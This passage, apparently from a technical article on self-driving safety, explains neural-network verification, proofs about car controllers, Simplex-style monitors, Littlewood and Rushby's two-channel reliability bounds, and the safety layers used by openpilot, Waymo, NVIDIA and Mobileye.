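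The 94% is a score on problems that researchers picked to be challenging but not hopeless, and the entrants voted on which groups of problems would count in the main track, so it doesn't mean that a verifier could settle 94% of the questions a car company might ask. Some of the problems were easy, and an intentionally basic tool that bounds the network once and never splits solved 46% of the full set.

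Verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or came without a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Relying on a verifier's result therefore means trusting the verifier itself. One long-term goal Ladner and colleagues name is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, as Isabelle does for the seL4 kernel. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds at every step, so an answer very close to the limit can differ from one machine to another.

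### Network sizes

These are some of the networks in the 2026 competition:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 |
| Classifier for small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

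NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo, at around 10 billion parameters, is about 70 times the size of VGG-16, the largest network in the table, and 770,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. Even the comparison with VGG-16 overstates what verifiers can handle, because the competition had only 18 problems about it, and the easiest let only a single pixel change. The image generators are large too, but they have only five inputs, so a verifier can cut the input range into small pieces instead of splitting units. Driving networks have far more inputs than any of these. Tesla's receives about 2 billion units of data for 30 seconds of driving.

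The competition includes transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, only because their designers shrank them to two or three layers. These small transformers classify about 60% of their test images correctly.

Developers can also train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the photographs correctly. The network with the largest share of proved answers classified 84% correctly. For 66% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. When the allowed change was 8 steps, a network trained for it classified 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%.

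A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85%, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 60% of the photographs. It ran out of time on 14%, compared with 7% for the narrower network. If all the unfinished cases had proved robust, the total would have been 75% for the wider network and 73% for the narrower one. The wider network may therefore be the more robust of the two, but the verifier could not prove this within its limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph.

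### Proofs about the car and its controller together

A proof that a network brakes when the gap is small doesn't show that the car will stop in time. For that, the proof has to include the car's motion. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the method with a toy car that can change its velocity instantly. The car is at position p, must keep p above 0, and chooses a new velocity v at least once every T seconds. Suppose it may choose any v for which

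p + Tv > 0

The condition p > 0 is an invariant, meaning that if it holds now, it will still hold when the car next chooses. The same argument applies at each later choice, so a proof about one step shows that a car starting with p > 0 is safe for a trip of any length.

In *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) present CoCoSaFe, a framework that applies this idea to the code that runs in the car. They observe that most formal work on automated driving covers the car's overall behaviour but not the deployed code, and that most work on the code leaves out the behaviour. Their examples are adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, and lane-keeping assistance.

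These two functions depend on each other. The lane keeper can't hold the car in its lane on a bend at every speed, and the cruise control can't guarantee a comfortable ride through the bend without information about how the car will steer. CoCoSaFe separates them with contracts. Each contract specifies what one function may assume and what it must guarantee. For instance, the cruise control could guarantee that the car stays below a maximum speed on each bend, and the lane keeper could then assume that limit.

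For each function, the engineers next calculate a safe set, a region of speeds, distances and positions within which a suitable controller can keep the car forever. A tool then checks that, from every state in the safe set, the code's command leads to another state in the set. This check needs only one step, although calculating the safe set can be slow. Earlier methods followed the code through many steps, and their running time generally grew exponentially with the number of steps.

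If the controller contains a network, CoCoSaFe uses a software checker to examine the ordinary code that loads and runs the network, and a neural-network verifier such as Marabou to examine the network itself. Nenchev and colleagues could verify or refute seven types of controller, some hand-written and some learned, within minutes on an ordinary workstation. The guarantee depends on the formal model of the car and its surroundings, and they also recommend testing to cover complex behaviour and edge cases that the model leaves out. Both functions assist the driver and take as input a few numbers, such as distance and speed, that other software has already extracted from the sensor data.

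### A neural highway driver

The main subject of Prebet and colleagues is a car on a highway, which they modelled in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about systems that combine software with physical motion. They proved that the car never collides, on these assumptions:

- There is one straight lane and one other car, which may speed up or brake however it likes within its physical limits.
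- Neither car reverses or exceeds a maximum speed.
- The controller has the exact positions and speeds, and it runs at least once every T seconds.
- The car can always brake at a rate of at least b, and the other car can never brake harder than B.
- The cars don't start in a position where a crash is already unavoidable.

When the car is following, the last assumption means that

gap > v²/2b − u²/2B + L

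Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the car ahead and L is the length of a car, with the gap measured from front bumper to front bumper. Take v = 30 m/s, u = 25 m/s, b = 5 m/s², B = 8 m/s² and L = 5 m. The car needs 90 m to stop and the one ahead needs 39 m, so the gap must be more than 56 m. Holding its speed for one more second before the next control decision requires another 30 m, and accelerating at 2 m/s² for that second instead requires another 43 m. The controller may do anything that leaves enough room, and otherwise it must brake.

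The proof holds for every value of the constants and for a trip of any length, and KeYmaera X checks the main part in about 15 seconds. It covers every controller that respects the condition. Whether a particular network does so is a separate question, which Prebet and colleagues put to a verifier called NCubeV, because most others couldn't handle the squared speeds. (The competition's specification language gained nonlinear arithmetic in 2026, and a secondary track included 50 problems on adaptive cruise control.)

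Prebet and colleagues reported that their first network, which had two layers of 256 units and chose between braking, coasting and accelerating, had no crashes in 1,000 simulated drives. NCubeV then found 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network chose an unsafe action, in a search that took 3.6 hours. Starting the simulator from examples in those regions produced 538 crashes, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the car in front made an emergency stop, the car controlled by the network crashed in 99.6% of drives.

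They trained a second network with more emergency stops and made it much smaller, with two layers of 16 units, to make it easier to verify. It never crashed in 1,000 drives behind a car that braked hard. NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions, this time with up to four cars ahead, and these led to 4,852 crashes in the standard simulator.

The study proved that an abstract controller is safe and showed that two real networks are unsafe. This result is useful because both networks had passed a test of 1,000 drives. It is also discouraging because a network with 32 hidden units failed to learn when to brake while following another car in a straight line.

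Much of the blame lies with the simulator, a widely used open-source program called highway-env, which differed from the written specification in several ways:

- In the specification, the "brake" action always slows the car. In the simulator's default settings, it lowers a target speed by 5. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 therefore gets a new target of 15 and speeds up. Prebet and colleagues changed this setting before they trained their networks.
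- The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the traffic formula that PDM-Closed also uses, and hardly ever brake hard. The first network had almost no chance to learn about emergency stops.
- The simulator seems to start its drives from a small part of the possible situations, so 1,000 drives never reached many of the dangerous ones.
- It moves the cars in small jumps of time. In 181 of the second network's 4,852 crashes, the car would have crashed even with full braking, which the proof rules out. With shorter jumps, these impossible crashes disappeared.

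In this case, the specification determined which version was right. Without one, the model could just as easily have been at fault. Prebet and colleagues also used the proved condition to check the first network's choices while it drove and replace the unsafe ones. This reduced its crashes behind a braking car from 99.6% of drives to none.

### A probabilistic guarantee for a whole driving system

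None of these methods can handle a complete driving stack with cameras. QuantiVA treats the stack as a black box and gives a weaker guarantee. Researchers tested it on Interfuser, a learned driving system. QuantiVA describes a traffic scenario with up to 12 numbers, such as another vehicle's speed, the density of fog and the height of the sun. For each setting of these numbers, the CARLA simulator runs the scenario and records the smallest distance between the car and any other road user. The run counts as safe if that distance is at least 0.2 m.

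QuantiVA then works as follows:

1. It runs at least 1,000 random settings in the simulator.
2. It trains a small network, with two layers of 50 units, to predict the smallest distance from the settings.
3. It finds the margin λ, the largest error of the small network on the sampled runs. With enough samples, a theorem guarantees with 99.9% confidence that the error stays within λ for at least 99% of all settings.
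4. It uses an ordinary verifier to check that the small network's prediction, minus λ, is at least 0.2 m for every setting.

If the check succeeds, Interfuser is safe in at least 99% of settings, with 99.9% confidence. If it fails, QuantiVA collects more samples where the small network did badly, or divides the settings into smaller regions and checks each one. If the check never succeeds but every sampled run was safe, QuantiVA reports a weaker result based only on the samples. The reasoning is that if more than 1% of settings were unsafe, the chance that 688 random ones would all be safe is less than 0.1%.

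The tests covered nine cases. QuantiVA gave the stronger guarantee for the full range of settings in one case of emergency braking and one of following a pedestrian. In a second case of each, it gave that guarantee for part of the range. It found unsafe runs when another vehicle cut in or ran a red light. A separate 14-day search found no failures where the stronger guarantee applied and six in a region where only the weaker one did.

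An unusually large λ was also informative, because it meant that Interfuser's driving was hard to predict. The researchers traced this to faults such as stopping for red lights that were far away or didn't exist. Because a stationary car rarely hits anything, ordinary crash tests would probably miss such faults.

A 1% failure rate is high for a car. If a car had to brake in an emergency once every 10,000 miles, failing in 1% of those cases would mean a failure every million miles. Lowering the limit from one in 100 to one in a million by sampling alone would take about 6.9 million runs without a failure. At 2.3 minutes each, that is about 30 years of computing for one scenario, although many computers could share the work. The percentage also assumes that every setting is equally likely, which isn't true of real weather or traffic. The guarantee covers only what the 12 numbers describe, and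 none of them represents an officer waving cars through a red light.

### No formula for a pedestrian

Faster verifiers would help with larger networks, but a more basic obstacle to proving that perception is correct is defining "correct" formally. The controllers above receive distances and speeds, so engineers can write the forbidden outputs as a formula. A pedestrian detector receives pixels, and a pedestrian is no easier to define in pixels than an officer's wave. A complete formula for recognizing pedestrians in pixels could itself be used as the detector.

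Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image that a person has labelled "pedestrian" and prove that the network's classification stays the same if no colour value changes by more than a small amount, such as 2 steps out of 255. This rules out one kind of failure for that image, in which faint noise makes the network miss the pedestrian. The proof doesn't cover images of other pedestrians, or even the same pedestrian after a small movement. If the person's dark sleeve moves one pixel to the left against a bright wall, some values change by 100 steps or more, which is outside the proven range.

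For example, the most accurate of the competition's traffic-sign networks recognises 96% of German test signs but only 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the test includes only types of sign that also exist in Germany. The robustness problems involve small changes to a few German images, so a verifier could solve all of them without revealing that the network does worse abroad. If the network misreads the original image, a proof of robustness would only show that it also misreads the changed versions.

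Engineers can avoid this obstacle by keeping perception out of the trusted base, but the best way to address it directly is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. In one group of competition problems, a generator network draws a picture of the road with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and four more numbers control the rest of the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and tries to prove that the estimate is always close to the chosen distance. This property specifies correct perception without defining a vehicle in pixels. Another group of problems does the same for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway, so the proof relates the aircraft's true position to its steering command.

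This approach makes the specification precise, but the proof has to assume that the generator is accurate. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which are at most 64 pixels wide in the vehicle problems. The network that estimates distance was trained together with the generator, so the two may share errors that images from a real camera would reveal.

Some researchers use measurements of real places instead of a learned generator. The competition's MetaRoom problems use dense 3D scans of rooms to calculate exactly how an image changes when the camera moves. The movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 30 m/s covers in a third of a microsecond. Larger movements would be more useful, but they change more pixels by larger amounts and leave more units undecided.

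The reply still has some merit, because engineers can take new road footage and measure how closely the generator can reproduce each frame, whereas nobody can define a pedestrian. The result would be a statistic instead of a proof, and it would be least reliable for rare scenes. If the training data included no officer in a yellow raincoat, the generator may be unable to produce one, and the proof would then not cover that officer.

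## Placing a small monitor beside a complex driver

Prebet and colleagues stopped their first highway network from crashing when the car ahead braked by replacing its unsafe choices. Their proof covered only the formula that identified those choices and the braking that replaced them, so the network could have been any size. Many developers hope to manage the whole trade-off between coverage and verification this way. A large driver that nobody can verify handles the wide range of situations, and engineers verify only a small monitor that can overrule it.

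### Sha's Simplex architecture

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a developer has verified a slow method, bubble sort, but can't verify a faster and more complicated program. The developer can still use the fast one safely:

1. The fast program may rearrange the list only through a small verified component, which lets it move items but not add, delete or alter them.
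2. When the fast program finishes, the component goes through the list once to check that the items are in order.
3. If the list passes and the fast program finished in time, the system outputs it. Otherwise bubble sort does the sorting.

The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a person could replace that program. Checking a million items takes about a million comparisons, while sorting them with bubble sort can take 500 billion.

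Driving commands are harder to check because nobody has a complete definition of a correct one. Sha's Simplex architecture therefore checks only whether the system can still be kept safe after a command. It pairs the complex controller with a simple, verified one, and engineers work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. A switch passes on the complex controller's command if the system will still be inside this region afterwards. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

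Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle, with a simple controller that only brakes, at 5 m/s². From a speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so the recovery region is every state in which the obstacle is further away than that. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 m. Suppose the obstacle is 42.5 m away and the switch makes a decision every tenth of a second:

- If the complex controller wants to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car will be 40.5 m from the obstacle after one step and will need 40.8 m to stop. The switch rejects the command and the car brakes.
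- If the complex controller wants to hold its speed, the car will be 40.5 m away and will need 40 m. The switch allows it, but will have to brake at the next step.

The switch can stay small because it does not have to check whether the car should have been on that road or in that lane.

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller, written for that aircraft, is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years and which engineers understood well. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary controller can handle.

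Besides verifying the simple controller itself, engineers must show that faults in the complex software can't corrupt that controller or the switch, that the controller always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have planned for. A delay alone can break the guarantee. If an overloaded processor delays the braking command by half a second, a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m further and, in the example above, hits the obstacle.

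Bubble sort still sorts the list, and the 777's secondary controller can still fly the aircraft, but a car controller that only brakes leaves the passengers stopped in the road.

### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use probability to work out how much safer a simple second system makes the whole. Their analysis grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s.

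Sizewell B has two protection systems, and either one can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement allowed it to fail at most once in every 1,000 times the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, which makes it simple enough that someone could seriously claim it has no design faults.

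Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let pB be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The bound follows in three steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability of a system failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
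3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Learning that B has a flaw somewhere therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

This gives

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

With pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.01, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The bound is cautious because it assumes an imperfect B fails every time A does.

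The multiplication wouldn't be valid if 0.01 were the share of demands on which B fails. Suppose 10% of demands are difficult, and neither channel ever fails on the others. A fails on 1% of the difficult demands and B on 10% of them, so their overall failure rates are 0.001 and 0.01. Even if the two fail independently within the difficult group, they both fail on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of all demands. That is one in 10,000, ten times the product of the two rates. In general,

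P(both fail) = (A's failure rate) × (B's failure rate) + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the demands that are hard for A are also hard for B. Developers rarely know it. Littlewood and Rushby cite careful experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently.

The figure of one in 100,000 is an average of two very different outcomes. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails through a design fault. The remaining 1% is the chance that B has a flaw, and the system may then fail as often as A does alone. A reactor should meet very few demands, but a fleet of identical cars might meet a million a year. The fleet's owner would have a 99% chance of no such failures in that year and a 1% chance of up to 1,000.

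In practice, assessors have to estimate both numbers, and their doubts about the two channels may be connected. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the developers of B may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one extra term, C:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + pA × pB

They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for C, which doubles the earlier result to one in 50,000. Random testing that matches real use can support a pA as low as about one in 10,000. They think proofs, tests and reviews could support a pB somewhere between one in 100 and one in 10,000, though they admit nobody has experience of estimating it. With the lowest of these values, pA × pB is only one in 100 million, and C accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk.

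One failure in final testing also disproves the claim that B is perfect, and under Littlewood and Rushby's scheme the developers must then replace the whole channel. That requirement is easier to accept for a hard-wired reactor trip than for car software that a company updates every few weeks.

### False activations

A second channel that can shut down a reactor can also shut it down for no reason. At a power station this mostly costs money, but elsewhere a false activation can be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to monitored systems, in which one channel operates the system and a monitor can only raise an alarm. Aircraft designers use this arrangement, and their guidelines allow an operating channel of moderate quality if the monitor meets the highest standard.

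For failures that the monitor should catch, the result resembles the earlier one:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + (failure rate of the working channel) × pB

M covers whatever the two channels share, such as sensors. Because pB multiplies a rate that is already low, even a modest pB of one in 1,000 helps a lot.

Only the monitor causes false alarms, so a reliable working channel does not reduce them. Littlewood and Rushby calculate that assessors may need to put the probability that the monitor has a flaw that causes false alarms as low as one in a million. A figure nearer one in 1,000 could be enough if a false alarm does little harm, or if tests show that even a flawed monitor would rarely raise one.

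American Airlines Flight 903 shows how dangerous a false alarm can be. In 1997 the aircraft, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. A monitor that checked for faulty data treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as physically implausible. The aircraft was in fact rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

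The monitor met its specification exactly, so a proof of its code would have succeeded. The specification was wrong about a rare situation, the kind in which a monitor is most likely to intervene. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in demanding near-certain perfection from a monitor when the property it checks is a poor sign of danger.

Measures meant to prevent false alarms can also block real ones. In 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms, since the main computers had more sensor data. The condition made the monitor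 depend on the system it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks instead, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and should rarely raise a false alarm.

### Why a car is harder to protect than a reactor

Nuclear engineers often base separate protection channels on different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure. A car's monitor lacks this separation if it takes its list of objects from the driving software. When perception misses a pedestrian, the planner doesn't brake and the monitor detects no problem with the plan. Such failures belong in C, and the table shows their effect when pA is 0.001.

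| Failures common to both channels (C) | Bound if pB = 0.01 | Bound if pB = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the driver and monitor have no failures in common, reducing pB by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by the same factor. But if perception misses something vital on one demand in 10,000, the same improvement to the monitor reduces the bound by only 9%, so more proof work on the monitor achieves very little.

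*The Safety Shell* (2023) reports simulations of several designs with parallel driving channels. Two-channel designs had more collisions when the same kind of fault affected perception in both channels. Adding a third channel helped the car keep driving, even though that channel had its own limitations. Another remedy is to give the backup its own perception. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a car with a fallback path that uses simpler, non-AI algorithms.

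A reactor also has a safe state that either channel can trigger directly, and Littlewood and Rushby say their two-channel design best suits such systems. A car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot reach a safe state for several seconds. Steiner concludes in *Safety Architectures for Self-Driving Cars* that such cars must be "fail-operational", meaning they must keep working after a failure. TTTech Auto is more optimistic in *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, arguing that a car is already on the ground and can quickly reach a safe place such as an emergency lane. The paper recommends a design by Kopetz with four parts: a primary driving system, a monitor, a fallback and a component that decides between them.

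To reach the emergency lane, though, the fallback has to perceive other vehicles, predict their movements and change lanes through gaps in traffic. If crossing two lanes takes ten seconds at 30 m/s, the car covers 300 m. When Hallgarten and colleagues added one lane-change rule to a simple planner, the rule caused collisions. A fallback that can reach the emergency lane is much harder to call "possibly perfect" than one that only brakes.

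The monitor can also cause harm by braking needlessly. Suppose the driving software makes a dangerous choice once every 100,000 miles and the monitor checks it ten times a second. At an average of 30 mph, the monitor makes 120 million checks between dangerous choices. If it wrongly rejects one safe plan in a million, the car will brake needlessly 120 times for every dangerous choice. If 1% of those stops led to a rear-end collision, the monitor would cause slightly more collisions than it could prevent.

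Adding sensors can increase unnecessary braking. In Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, the driver-assistance company Mobileye says that a car with three kinds of sensor will brake unnecessarily about three times as often if any one of them can trigger the brakes. The severity of the braking matters too. In the tests in *The Safety Shell*, a monitor that enforced fixed safe distances had to brake at 8 m/s², an emergency stop, and couldn't get the car moving again when an object stayed in front.

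An older experiment, *SafetyNet* (2021), had more encouraging results. It placed a rule-based fallback layer over a learned planner. The layer took over when, for example, the planned path left the drivable area or led into another road user's predicted position. In simulation it cut collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but increased instances of overly passive driving by 29.5%. The drop in uncomfortable braking suggests that a monitor that intervenes early can prevent more hard stops than it causes, at least when the planner makes many mistakes. With a better planner, the monitor would have fewer collisions to prevent but would still raise false alarms.

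### Openpilot's safety layer

Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company Comma, has a small monitor. Openpilot uses a neural network to keep a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. A human driver supervises it at all times, so it is a Level 2 system.

The network runs on a device with cameras. Its commands reach the car through the panda, a separate piece of hardware that connects the device to the car's own computers. The panda's software blocks any command that breaks its rules. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, on Comma's blog, explains that the panda keeps a variable called "controls_allowed", which becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it or presses the brake. While the variable is false, the panda blocks control commands.

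The panda also limits how hard openpilot can steer, accelerate and brake, so that the driver has time to react. Comma's documentation page, *Safety*, gives 0.9 seconds as the time the car needs to move one metre off course at maximum steering, which corresponds to a steady sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s². A car 1.8 m wide in the centre of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side, so if the network steered as hard as it could in the wrong direction, the driver would have a little under a second before the car crossed the line.

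Comma checks this code far more thoroughly than the Autoware developers had checked theirs. The project page for *opendbc*, which holds the safety rules for each car, lists these measures:

- An automatic tool checks the code against MISRA C:2012, a set of guidelines that restricts programmers to safer uses of the C language.
- A further test checks that the tool detects violations.
- Each supported variant of a car has its own unit tests.
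- The tests must run 100% of the lines of safety code.

Full line coverage still doesn't prove that code is correct, since tests can run every line of the traffic-light code without revealing that two rules are in the wrong order. But the panda's rules use only a few simple inputs, such as the state of the brake pedal and the size of the steering command, so engineers have far fewer combinations to consider. Those inputs also have exact definitions, unlike a pedestrian in a camera image.

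Comma says that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, and it invites other developers to change the network as they like. But developers who modify the safety code must keep and pass the full set of safety tests, and may not use the openpilot name. Comma's claim is reasonable for the panda's two guarantees, that the driver can take over and that the car won't move too abruptly. Neither guarantee covers red lights, cyclists or stopped lorries. If the network fails to detect a stopped lorry and holds the car's speed, every command it sends is within the panda's limits.

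Simulations confirm that openpilot needs help with such cases. *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems* (2022) notes that openpilot isn't designed for emergency collision avoidance. It reports ten runs of each of 48 scenarios in which openpilot drove behind another vehicle, and the same starting position could lead to a safe result in one run and a collision in another. According to *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), a more recent version of openpilot avoided accidents in most scenarios, including ones where another car cut in, but still failed in some.

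The human driver supplies the missing coverage. Comma writes in its blog post that "in a level 2 system, doing nothing is always a safe option". If the panda blocks every command, the driver steers. The trusted base therefore includes the driver but not the network. Comma also tells developers not to weaken the camera-based software that checks whether the driver is paying attention. That software is separate from the panda, and the panda's tests don't show that it works.

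When a monitor for a driverless car blocks a bad command, it must have a better one available, because doing nothing is dangerous. On a motorway bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that stops steering at 30 m/s will cross its lane line in about one second. The monitor therefore needs knowledge of the road.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo wrote in December 2025 that its cars have a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that checks the paths a learned model generates. In August 2026 Waymo described the layer as "AI-based". It checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, using reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

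A few lines of code can check that a path doesn't require more grip than the tyres have, or that the car can stop before it reaches any listed object. Traffic law is much harder to reduce to a few lines, since a car may pass a red light when an officer waves it through. A checker without AI would either block the car in such cases or need a long list of exceptions. This may be why Waymo uses machine learning in the layer, though the company doesn't give that reason or the layer's size.

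If a large learned model makes the final decision, Littlewood and Rushby's bound no longer helps. Developers expect any such model to be wrong about something, so pB is practically 1 and the bound becomes pA × 1 = pA, the same as for the driving software alone.

The layer may still prevent most accidents, but Waymo would have to show this by measurement. Suppose the driving software proposes a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles. To be 95% confident that the layer catches at least 99% of them, Waymo would need about 300 dangerous proposals in a row without a miss, which would take 30 million miles. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could do this within months. But the result would apply only to that combination of driving software and validation layer and to the mix of dangers the cars met, and the evidence would be weakest for the rarest dangers.

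The layer's independence also matters. Waymo says that the part of its Foundation Model that generates the car's path also produces signals for validating paths, and that readable outputs such as the list of objects make validation on the road possible. If the layer relies on these outputs, an error in them can affect both the driver and its checker. Waymo may well give the layer other information, and "separate" could mean separate code, separate training or separate sensors.

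The recalls offer some indirect evidence. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones and onto closed freeway lanes in 2026, after the company had described the layer. Unless the layer was inactive there, it failed to stop them. The incidents alone don't show whether the layer received wrong information about the cones or had the right information but no suitable rule.

### NVIDIA's and Mobileye's parallel stacks

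NVIDIA's driving software, DRIVE AV, uses two complete stacks. In its announcement for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA says that an end-to-end AI stack does the core driving while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel and provides guardrails. Elsewhere NVIDIA calls the second stack a "safety-certified perception and planning stack". Because it has its own perception, the two stacks should share fewer failures. But software that perceives the road and plans a path is not a small monitor. Autoware, which does the same job in a broadly classical way, has more than 200,000 lines of code.

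How the car chooses between the stacks also matters. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) cites NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq as saying that the car takes the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's. In Simplex, the simple controller's recovery region sets a firm limit. If the car instead weighs safety against comfort in a single score, engineers must also verify the scoring. RoboHorizon also reports that both stacks run on one chip, in which case a hardware fault or an overload could affect both. This is less serious in the CLA than in a robotaxi because the CLA's system is only Level 2.

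Mobileye divides its perception into two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* explains that each has to detect everything and build a full model of the surroundings, and that the camera subsystem can drive a car by itself. Neither subsystem is small enough to support a claim of perfection.

In its safety methodology, Mobileye multiplies the two subsystems' probabilities of missing a critical object to get the probability that both miss it. Littlewood and Rushby warn against this multiplication. If each subsystem misses one object in 10,000, the product is one in 100 million. But if the radar and lidar also miss 1% of the objects that the cameras miss, the true figure is one in a million, 100 times higher. Both subsystems might miss a thin, dark object lying flat on the road, for example. Cameras and lidar work on different physical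 principles, so their failures should overlap less than those of two camera systems. The benefit is probably large, but Mobileye would have to measure the overlap to know how large.

Mobileye combines the results using a method it calls Primary-Guardian-Fallback. For a yes/no question, such as whether there is an object ahead, three systems can vote. Voting doesn't work for the lane's position, because three systems will produce three slightly different estimates. Mobileye therefore has the primary system estimate the position and the guardian check whether that estimate is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback's estimate.

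The car ends up with a wrong answer in these cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its answer.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its answer, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects its answer and the fallback is wrong.

Each case requires two errors. If each system is wrong with probability ε and the errors are independent, the total probability of these cases is at most about 3ε². With ε = 0.001, that is three in a million, compared with one in 1,000 for a single system. Independence is again the weakest assumption, and here it has to hold for all three pairs of systems.

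TÜV SÜD, a German certification body, certified Mobileye's safety approach for Level 4 in May 2026. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, set two requirements for such a system: it should go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and it should eliminate unreasonable risk. They add the second because a system with a good average can still drive recklessly at times.

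Mobileye uses redundancy for perception because questions such as whether there is a car ahead have a right answer. People may disagree on whether to give way to that car at a junction, so a guardian has no fact to check the planner's choice against. For those decisions, Mobileye uses written rules that define how much distance a car must keep and what other drivers may reasonably be expected to do.

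## Writing driving safety as rules a monitor can check

Mobileye calls these written rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the fact that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway may have vehicles on every side, and if they all close in, it can't escape. RSS therefore has a more modest aim, which is that the car should never cause a crash and should make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It begins with five rules that most driving instructors would accept:

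- Don't run into the vehicle in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, do so.

A monitor can't check "recklessly", so most of the work goes into replacing these words with formulas.

### The safe following distance

The first rule becomes a minimum gap, calculated from a worst case. The front car, travelling at v_f, suddenly brakes at b_max. The rear car, travelling at v_r, accelerates at a for the ρ seconds it takes to respond, then brakes at b_min, a gentler rate than b_max.

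1. During the response time, the rear car travels v_r × ρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
2. It then needs another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop.
3. The front car stops after v_f²/(2b_max).
4. The gap has to cover the difference:

d = v_r × ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, as it can be when the front car is much faster, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. The front car brakes harder, so once it is slower than the rear car it stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

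When the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof that cars following this rule in a lane don't collide. The proof uses KeYmaera X, the program that Prebet and colleagues used for their highway car. The paper's method also extends the proof to Python code that can run in a simulator.

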